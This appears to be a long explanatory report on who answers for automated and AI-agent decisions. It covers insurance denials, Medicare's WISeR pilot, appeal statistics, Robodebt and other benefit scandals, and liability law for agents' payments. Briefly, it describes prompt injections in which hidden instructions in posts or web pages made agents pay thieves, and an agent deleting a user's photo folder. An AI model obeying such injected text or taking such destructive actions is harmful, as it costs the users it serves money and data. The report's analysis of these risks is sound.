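In February 2025, a judge let part of the suit proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims focus on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs might therefore win without proving how often nH Predict was wrong.

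The plaintiffs still need evidence of how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The company wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether it had "used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors" for the named patients, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. No individual patient could have obtained those documents by appealing a denial of coverage.

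### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. CMS then began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year pilot in six states. It covers 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can request approval first, or treat the patient and let a contractor review the claim before Medicare pays, according to CGS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

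Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. A human clinician must review every denial, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for care (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce their pay by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

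The penalty a contractor faces for losing an appeal is weak if few people appeal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, which means fewer than 2% of denials were overturned on appeal. Those appeals concerned services outside WISeR, but if WISeR appeals went the same way, a contractor would keep its share of the savings on about 98% of its denials.

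Some patients could not easily have appealed, because they had no proper decision to appeal. Hanson reports that in February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. In Washington, doctors received blank or incomplete letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona contractor said its problems had not affected clinical reviews.

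Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. EFF considers these denial rates unusually high, but they don't show how many denials were wrong, and traditional Medicare already denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024.

Patients can also lose time even when they aren't denied care. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection because he didn't find out that he now needed approval until he arrived for his first appointment (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

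The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a *JAMA* study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% over the first six months and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include but left out, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

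The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they did not receive. Some may have been denied it, but others may have had a doctor who decided the paperwork was not worth it. Appeal statistics would not include this second group, because nobody had denied them anything.

In June, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for the pilot's approval, denial and appeal rates in each state (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*; Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal of the pilot.

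### How many denials people overturn

KFF's latest figures, for 2024, cover two kinds of denial. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, mostly report refusals made before treatment. Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, report refusals to pay after treatment (KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026).

| | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov, in-network |
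|---|---|---|
| Denials | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) | 85 million (19% of claims) |
| Share of denials that people appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 80.7% | 34–37% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | 9.3% | About 0.1% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. HealthCare.gov has a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of denials on appeal, but the counts it published imply 63%.

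The low appeal rate on HealthCare.gov is less worrying than it seems, because some denials can be resolved without an appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A clinic can sometimes get paid by filing a new claim, but the original still counts as a denial. However, even patients with a strong case may not know their options. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults and 34% of marketplace customers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

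The same survey found that one in ten people who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. That rate already accounts for people who didn't file because they didn't know they could, so multiplying it by the 40% who knew they could would understate how many people both knew and filed.

Rules can also remove steps that people would otherwise have to take to contest a decision. A Medicare Advantage plan that rejects an appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to know that this second review exists. Patients with HealthCare.gov insurers have to request an outside review themselves, and they did so for only about 4% of rejected appeals.

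### What a reversal rate cannot show

The 80.7% figure covers only the denials people appealed. Unless those were typical of the rest, it doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers get about four in five of all denials wrong.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that the insurer reverses, and u the unknown error rate among denials nobody appeals. If every reversal corrects an error and every rejected appeal was rightly rejected, the overall error rate is

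e = a × r + (1 − a) × u = 0.093 + 0.885u

| Error rate among denials nobody appealed | Overall error rate | Wrong denials in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 18% | 0.7 million |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million |

The appeal figures are consistent with all four rows. Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, which would make unappealed denials more accurate than appealed ones. But the sickest and least supported patients may be the least able to appeal, and their denials could be wrong just as often. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document.

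The lawsuit over nH Predict shows how misleading it can be to treat the reversal rate on appeal as an error rate. The complaint alleges a 90% error rate, which the plaintiffs based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) notes that this figure went viral again in September 2026. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, the true error rate could be anything from about 0.2% to nearly 100%, because we don't know how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

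Errors in denials that nobody appeals go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

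The two figures are compatible because people appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019, so appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. If 13% of denials were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes, and fewer if some reversals depended on new documents. The 13% comes from a small sample that predates today's AI tools, so it may not hold now, but it is a much better kind of evidence about how often denials are wrong than a reversal rate.

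### Three failures in public benefits

Governments began automating decisions about benefits before they had AI agents. In the three best-known failures, individual appeals did not prevent large-scale harm.

| Case | What the system did | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits (risk model used 2013–2019) | Scored applications for risk, partly by nationality, and sent the highest to officials | More than 40,000 parents whom the government has recognised as victims |
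| Robodebt, Australia (2015–2019) | Spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment if it differed from what she had reported | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
| MiDAS, Michigan (2013–2015) | Compared records on unemployment claims and issued fraud findings, often with no human check | About 40,000 people wrongly accused |

In Michigan, most people failed at the first step. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent questions to the claimant's online account or last known address. Many had stopped checking the account after they found work. The system treated a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

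The unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from a federal lawsuit and government scrutiny. It later rechecked its past cases, including those nobody had appealed, and found that 85% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Findings in which a person had played some part were wrong less often, but still 44% of the time.

Robodebt miscalculated debts by averaging people's income over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits while earning nothing. The system would have treated her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she would have appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. People in her position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

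People who appealed could win. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government kept averaging and did not challenge his rulings in a higher tribunal, where a decision would have been public. First-level decisions were private, so other people could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government recalculated it to zero, which left her little to sue over. Victoria Legal Aid then helped Deanna Amato bring a second test case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The scheme then collapsed, and a class action and a royal commission followed.

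The four-step formula does not include correcting the system that made the error. Under Robodebt, an appellant could complete every step and have her own debt cancelled while the same calculation went on producing debts for other people.

Dutch parents noticed the decisions and many went to court, but they lost. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a family could have to repay the whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare fee. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Parents also struggled to get their complete files, so they often couldn't tell what they had supposedly done wrong. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing until the practice became a national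 scandal. A parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The risk model was one of several ways officials selected families, so it did not cause every case.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt averaged incomes, MiDAS followed rules, and the Dutch model learned to rank applications but did not plan or take further steps. An AI agent might have prevented some of the harm, for example by noticing that a woman had lost her job in June and asking her for one payslip.

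The procedural failures carry over most directly to AI agents because they did not depend on the technology. An organisation that treats a missing reply as an admission will harm people whether a rule-based system or a language model sent the question. So will one that cannot deliver its decision letters, as happened in the first weeks of WISeR. Scale also carries over, because a single mistaken instruction to an agent can affect every case it handles.

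The Dutch case shows how human review of a model's output can fall short. Officials received a high score from the model but no information about what had caused it, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. An official who reviews an agent's recommendation has a similar problem if she sees only the conclusion, or a fluent explanation that may not describe how the agent reached it.

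AI agents' decisions may be harder to challenge as a group because they may not share a single faulty rule. Once a court knew how Robodebt averaged incomes, it could see what was wrong with every debt that rested on averaging alone. An agent, however, might refuse one claimant because it misread a payslip and another because it used an outdated web page. Challengers would then need statistics from many cases, or would have to challenge something common to all of them, such as a missing human review. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case have taken the second approach by relying on the promise that clinicians would decide.

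### Whether people can reach a human

A person with authority to change a decision can help someone who doesn't understand the appeal process. The CMA noted that many AI customer-service agents can hand cases to staff, but this does not show how many customers reach an employee or whether that employee can help them.

In WISeR, a government programme, AI helps prepare decisions. Clinicians review the denials, but doctors and patients may not be able to speak to one. Medical practices in Ohio complained to CMS in March about poor communication from the contractor, Innovaccer. According to EFF's records, one practice said it could not get answers for weeks while patients were in pain. These practices chose to complain, so their experience may not be typical. CMS separately told the Arizona contractor that it might lack adequate processes for handling complaints.

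Some companies have found that they cut human contact too far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had promoted a chatbot that it said did the work of 700 customer-service staff, but in May 2025 its chief executive said the company was hiring again so that customers could always speak to a person. In a Qualtrics survey of more than 20,000 consumers, published that October, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI uses in general. Qualtrics sells software for managing customer service. Its question measured satisfaction, so a customer might have counted as a success even if an AI agent had politely refused them a valid refund.

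Spain went further than most countries in December 2025, when it passed a law giving customers of large companies the right to ask for a person instead of an automated service. Companies have a year to comply. The right will help with refunds only if the person who answers can grant one. A regulator could test this by having people make valid complaints and recording how long it takes to reach an employee who can reverse the decision. Counting the calls answered by a human would not show whether those employees can overturn the agent's refusal or only read it out.

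### When AI writes the appeal

A patient can now give a chatbot her denial letter and insurance policy and get a draft appeal within minutes. Start-ups such as Counterforce Health in North Carolina have built tools for this. KFF expects AI to help patients and doctors with appeals, though it doubts that federal oversight will keep up.

These tools mainly help with filing, the step where most people drop out. A patient may also learn from them about a right she didn't know she had. They can't help someone who never received a decision. Their drafts can also contain made-up medical studies or misquote the policy, and relying on such a draft could weaken a patient's good case.

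Vendors' success rates are a poor measure of how much AI appeal tools help, because people who seek out a tool may have stronger cases than those who do not. The overall success rate could even fall if the tools work. Out of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients and doctors now appeal 115 and win about 93. If AI raised the number of appeals to 400 and half succeeded, the success rate would drop from 81% to 50%, but 200 patients would get their care, more than twice as many as now.

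If people challenged half of all Medicare Advantage denials, insurers would have to handle 2 million appeals a year instead of about 470,000. Insurers could reduce this work by approving more requests at the start. They could also use AI to reject appeals as quickly as patients' AI writes them. Patients would then get answers sooner, but those answers might come from the same kind of system that first refused them and overlook the same things.

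Medicare Advantage partly protects against this by requiring a physician who was not involved in the original denial to review appeals about medical necessity. But reviewers with four times as many files and an AI summary of each might approve the summaries by habit, as many programmers do with permission prompts. More appeals could then make each human review less useful.

AI could also widen the gap between patients. Campos already knew his defibrillator well when he used AI to draft his complaint. If insurers come to expect polished appeals that cite the policy and the medical literature, someone who writes a short letter in her second language may fare worse than she does today.

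### Appealing alone or together

An individual appeal can get a patient her injection within days or weeks, and she doesn't have to show that the insurer has treated anyone else badly. Collective challenges are slower, but they can change the rule behind the decision and help people who never appealed.

Class actions let plaintiffs demand internal documents, and the threat of a large payout gives the company a reason to settle. They can also take years. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and in May 2026 the court was still moving the deadlines for deciding whether the suit could go ahead as a class action (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs propose to measure part of the harm by how much members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). That could spare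 them from proving case by case which denials were wrong, but refunding premiums would not make up for the weeks of nursing care that patients missed.

An ombudsman is free for victims and can investigate without waiting for all of them to complain. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman's 2017 report helped expose the injustice, but the tax authority did not have to follow its recommendations. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt the same year and failed to stop it. The royal commission later found that officials had misled that investigation about the scheme's legality. An ombudsman needs the power to inspect the system and its records directly, because the organisation's own account may be wrong.

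Of these routes, only audits can measure how many wrong decisions go unchallenged. A random sample of 400 refusals is usually enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, provided that the reviewers can see the full file and don't know whether the person appealed. A regulator can use the results to decide whether to reopen the remaining cases, though an audit alone won't get anyone's claim paid. Michigan's unemployment agency reopened past cases only after a lawsuit, and many of the people it cleared had never filed an appeal.

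## Who bears the cost when oversight fails

When nobody catches or reverses an agent's mistake, the loss usually stays with the user or the person the agent decided about. The organisation that deployed the agent may still keep the savings from using it. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026) describes this as a debt that organisations run up and other people pay.

### Agentic literacy debt

Nama argues that existing ideas of AI literacy assume users can evaluate what an AI does, reverse it and control it, and that agents break all three assumptions at once. A user never sees most of an agent's steps, so she can't evaluate them the way she can evaluate a chatbot's answer. She can reconsider a chatbot's bad advice before following it, but an agent may already have sent the money. And when she delegates to an agent instead of acting on a chatbot's advice herself, she becomes "a principal with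 authority but without visibility".

Agentic literacy debt is the deficit that builds up when organisations deploy agents at scale without giving people the knowledge and means to govern them. Nama says it compounds in three ways. First, people get used to granting permissions without scrutiny, and agents keep the access they receive. Second, each new agent interacts with earlier ones, which makes the chain harder to follow. Third, an organisation that teaches its users nothing about its first agent has no staff or materials ready for the second, and catching up takes more resources each time.

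The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum give some support to the second of these. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), they warn that errors can cascade through systems of several agents and make it harder to establish who was responsible.

The debt metaphor comes from software, where "technical debt" means the future work created by a shortcut taken now. A company that writes careless code usually has to repair it later, so it has some reason to stop. In 2021 Catherine Petrozzino described an "ethical debt" in AI that lacks this check, because organisations incur it by deploying systems without first looking for ethical problems, but marginalised communities suffer the consequences. Nama keeps this mismatch but says the debt is incurred at deployment rather than design, and grows each time someone uses the agent.

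### How well the argument holds up

Nama's paper doesn't show how much financial loss or other harm agents have caused. Nama collected no data and describes the evidence, which comes mostly from neighbouring fields, as illustrative. The paper cites reported 2024 fraud losses of $12.5 billion (US Federal Trade Commission) and $16.6 billion (FBI), but these figures cover fraud of every kind. It also cites a projection that generative AI could bring US banking fraud losses to between $22 billion and $40 billion by 2027, which isn't about agents. The health evidence concerns diagnostic software and chatbot advice, including the study in which people trusted inaccurate answers from GPT-3.

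The evidence that the debt compounds is weaker than the evidence that it exists. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners had become less careful with permission prompts over time, which is consistent with habituation. But experienced users of Claude Code interrupt their agent more often than new users, and programmers in the experiment on silent defects got better at fixing them after feedback. To show that the debt grows, researchers would have to measure the same skills in similar people at two dates and compare the change with how agents' capabilities changed over the same period.

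Some of Nama's descriptions of products are too sweeping. He or she writes that every major agent platform asks users for a single blanket permission and that agents typically carry permissions from one session to the next. But some of the products Michael and Roesner tested in 2026 already offered finer settings or started new sessions without earlier access, so better design had addressed part of the complaint.

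The strongest part of the argument is the mismatch between who decides and who bears the consequences. This point holds whether or not the debt grows, and a simple model is enough to explain it.

### When a costly agent is still profitable

Suppose an airline uses an agent instead of staff to rebook passengers after cancellations. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent saves the airline $4 a case, but it makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and each mistake costs $300, perhaps because a passenger misses a prepaid tour. The expected loss from mistakes is 0.02 × $300, or $6 a case, so using the agent causes an overall net loss of $2 a case.

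The airline will still use the agent if passengers bear enough of the loss. If the airline pays a quarter of the expected loss, or $1.50 a case, it still gains $2.50 a case after that cost. Passengers lose the other $4.50, so the airline and its passengers together lose $2 a case.

In general, deployment pays the deployer when

s > a × p × L

where s is its saving per case, a is the share of the loss it bears, p is the error rate and L is the loss from each error. With these numbers, the airline would stop using the agent only if it had to bear more than two-thirds of the loss.

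So far the model leaves out what passengers gain. An agent can rebook someone in minutes, while the queue for staff might last all evening. Suppose each passenger saves effort worth $1 and avoids a delay worth $3.

| Gain or loss per case | Airline's saving and errors only | With passengers' benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | +$2.50 | +$2.50 |
| Passengers | −$4.50 | −$0.50 |
| Both together | −$2.00 | +$2.00 |

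Now the agent is worth having, and an airline that held it back until it made fewer errors would also impose a cost. Passengers still lose slightly on average, and the results are very uneven. Out of every 100, 98 gain $4 each and two lose $221 each. If the airline bore half of the loss, both sides would gain $1 a case. Any share between a third and two-thirds would leave both better off, so making deployers pay more need not stop them from using agents.

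The share of losses a deployer bears also affects how much it spends on safety. Suppose a check costing $1 per case would halve the error rate and so prevent $3 of expected losses per case. An airline that bears a quarter of the losses would save only 75 cents per case, so it won't pay for the check, even though the check prevents more in losses than it costs. The airline would pay for it if it bore more than a third of the losses.

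Leaving some of the loss with users gives them a reason to be careful, which helps when care can prevent the loss. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers caught only about 14% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, and a traveller can't check a flight change made by an airline's AI agent until after it has happened. A deployer that knows its agent's error rate can usually do more than users to lower it.

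Under legal liability, a deployer may also bear a much smaller share of the losses than the law intends. The hypothetical insurer corrected only 7.2% of its refusals, through successful appeals. If the airline owed full compensation but only 7.2% of the passengers it harmed obtained it, its expected cost would be 43 cents a case instead of $6. To bear the full cost of its mistakes, it would have to pay each successful claimant about 14 times their loss. This gives regulators a reason to impose fines as well as letting people claim compensation.

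Some mistakes make money for the deployer. If an agent wrongly refuses a $300 refund, the airline keeps the money unless the passenger wins it back. The contractors in Medicare's WISeR pilot have a similar incentive, since they earn a share of what the government saves. Concern for reputation can counter this incentive, but only if customers notice the errors and can switch to another company.

### Blaming the person who clicked "approve"

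The deployer may also escape blame, which can determine who pays. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. The human becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system by taking the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened.

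One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised errors by the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

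Someone who approves an agent's purchase can end up in the same position. Suppose the wedding guest's agent shows her a $380 fare, the airline and an approve button, which she presses. The flight lands two hours after the ceremony starts. The provider will have a record of when she approved the ticket and could argue that the mistake was hers.

The user could have refused, but the approval prompt gave her no reason to. If it had read "lands at 2 pm, after the ceremony begins", blaming her would be much more reasonable. An approval is good evidence of a user's choice only if the screen showed her what she was choosing.

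*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, advises providers to record what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. The advice is meant to protect providers, and a log that stores only the word "approved" helps only them. A complete record could also help the consumer, because it would show what the approval prompt left out.

Elish's concept is a way to analyse blame, not a legal defence, and it doesn't measure how often courts or companies blame users unfairly. Some payment rules already reject such blame, while others come close to requiring it.

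### When a company's agent makes the mistake

The law is clearest when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA tells UK businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The CMA also expects businesses to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers.

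A Canadian case had much the same result two years earlier. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

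Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

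In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal declined to make the customer bear the loss from a chatbot's mistake. But it is a small-claims decision that other courts don't have to follow, and the chatbot only gave information. Moffatt also had unusually good evidence because he had a screenshot of the conversation. If an agent refused a refund in the background, the customer would have no comparable evidence, and few people would spend more than a year pursuing C$650.

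The US Federal Trade Commission takes a similar view of business liability. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan writes that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

These rules give the customer someone to claim against, but they don't settle how the deployer and the developer divide the loss. A shop that licenses an agent from a large AI company may have to accept a contract that leaves it with all the losses. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise argues that essential gaps remain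 in legal liability for agents, especially for the developers of AI models. In the airline example, the company best placed to lower the error rate may bear none of the loss.

### When a person's own agent buys the wrong thing

A user whose own agent books the wrong flight has a harder time getting her money back, because the airline sold what the agent ordered. Her complaint is with the agent's provider, whose terms of service may limit what she can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, which predate ChatGPT Wallet, capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, which is less than the wedding guest's ticket cost.

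Terms like these aren't always enforceable. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and doesn't let them contract out of that duty. It also doesn't bind consumers to unfair terms. The DRCF confirms that such protections apply to providers of agents. A court would still have to decide what reasonable care means for software that interprets a vague request.

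On 30 October 2026, the four UK regulators published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The joint statement confirms that providers are already subject to the law, but it cannot create a new right to a refund. In March, the CMA had listed clear liability when an agent acts outside its customer's instructions as one of the safeguards a good service would have. The CMA was describing what businesses ought to arrange, so users can't assume their provider has done it.

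The regulators followed this on 16 November with a letter to ministers about their work on personal agents and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). They complained that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore, who has long worked on digital government, points out that the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, and that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A consumer remedy such as a chargeback won't help someone whose agent enters the wrong income on a benefit claim.

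When an agent's purchase goes wrong, many users will first turn to their bank or card company. In the United States, their chances of getting the money back depend heavily on how they paid. Goodwin explains the rules for debit and credit cards, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) discusses newer payment systems.

| How the user paid | How the law decides whether she authorised it | What happens if the agent exceeded her instructions |
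|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | She did if she gave the agent her payment credentials | The loss is probably hers |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | She did if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | She can dispute goods she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss |
| Newer systems, such as stablecoins | Federal payment law may not apply | She may have no way to dispute the payment |

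Even paying by credit card might not protect the wedding guest, because the airline is ready to provide the flight it agreed to, which lands at two. Goodwin gives a case that is harder to decide, in which an agent books a connection that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition of her request. Whether she succeeds against the provider depends on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

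Lawyers disagree on some of this. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled in the banks' favour, while Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents' purchases could dramatically increase banks' liability. Regulation E is open to dispute because its exception covers payments by "a person" to whom the consumer gave her card. Software is not a legal person, but a bank would probably answer that she gave her card to the company behind the software, which is one. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, notes that regulators have not yet applied the test to AI agents and that no US, EU or UK law in force in November was written for agents' purchases.

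Banks can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers hold the conversation records and can change the agent, so the loss would fall on a party able to reduce it. This approach would also require a workable way to tell an agent's error from a user's change of mind.

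At present, shops may bear the cost when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that people who dislike what an agent bought will try returns and chargebacks, in which a card company takes the money back from the merchant. Large retailers can negotiate contracts that move this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones usually can't. A florist could therefore lose both the flowers and the payment because a customer's agent misread a request.

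### When an attacker takes over the agent

Hijacked agents raise a different question, because they can make payments that the user clearly did not want. Nama describes attacks on users of OpenClaw, a popular agent that can work with email, calendars and a computer's command line. Attackers hid instructions in public social media posts, and agents that read the posts made cryptocurrency payments their owners had not authorised. As with EchoLeak, the users had no suspicious step to refuse.

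US law protects people generously when a thief steals their debit card. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a customer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. If she reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the relevant statement, she owes at most $500. After that, there is no limit on what she owes for further payments the thief makes. A bank can't make her pay more because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

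Suppose instructions hidden in a web page make the wedding guest's agent pay a thief $900 with her debit card on Monday. She notices the payment that day but doesn't call the bank until Friday, after the agent has paid the thief another $600 on Thursday.

- If the bank treats the card as stolen, she owes $500, made up of $50 from Monday's payment and $450 from Thursday's. Had she called by Wednesday, she would have owed $50.
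- If the bank treats the payments as made by someone to whom she gave her card, she owes the whole $1,500.

It is not yet clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised when a thief manipulates an AI agent into making it. A payment is unauthorised if a thief gets the card by fraud, but in this attack the agent has the card and the thief never does. The rule that protects even a customer who writes down her PIN could therefore leave a blameless user of an agent with the entire bill. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks voluntarily promise their customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, but that promise also depends on what counts as unauthorised.

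The user might instead claim against the company whose software let the attack through. The British government announced in its October 2026 budget that it will consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that ministers have not said whether they want a right to sue, legal duties on vendors or both. The budget doesn't mention agents, but a prompt injection that drains a bank account would be an obvious test of any new rule.

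### When the agent counts as a defective product

Victims can also seek compensation under product liability law, which doesn't require them to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally.

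The directive addresses several problems that users of agents face elsewhere. Companies can't exclude liability through terms of service. The maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the underlying model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect was likely, the court must presume the defect, though the company can rebut that presumption. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability, so a successful prompt injection would not by itself excuse a company whose product had poor security.

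But the new rules don't cover the most common losses from shopping agents. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent removed a folder containing 15 years of family photographs. Under the new rules, an owner in the EU could claim the cost of recovering them, and possibly something for distress if her country's law allows it. The wedding guest could claim nothing, because a wasted fare is a purely financial loss. Someone whose bank's agent wrongly refused her a loan couldn't claim either.

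The new rules have two further limits that matter for agents. Products already on the market before the deadline generally stay under the old rules, so the new ones might not cover an assistant launched in September until its developer substantially changes it. Courts can also reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault. A company could argue that the user was at fault for clicking "approve", and the judge would have to decide whether the approval step gave the user a real chance to prevent the harm.

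In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to address losses that product liability law misses, including those caused by discrimination. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore depend on each country's ordinary law, and claimants may have to explain how a system they have never seen went wrong.

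The UK is considering rules similar to the new EU ones. The current law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, lets people claim for injury and some property damage without proving fault, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes to cover software and AI systems, compensate people for destroyed data, and let courts presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, so any change in the law will not come soon.

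### What people have lost so far

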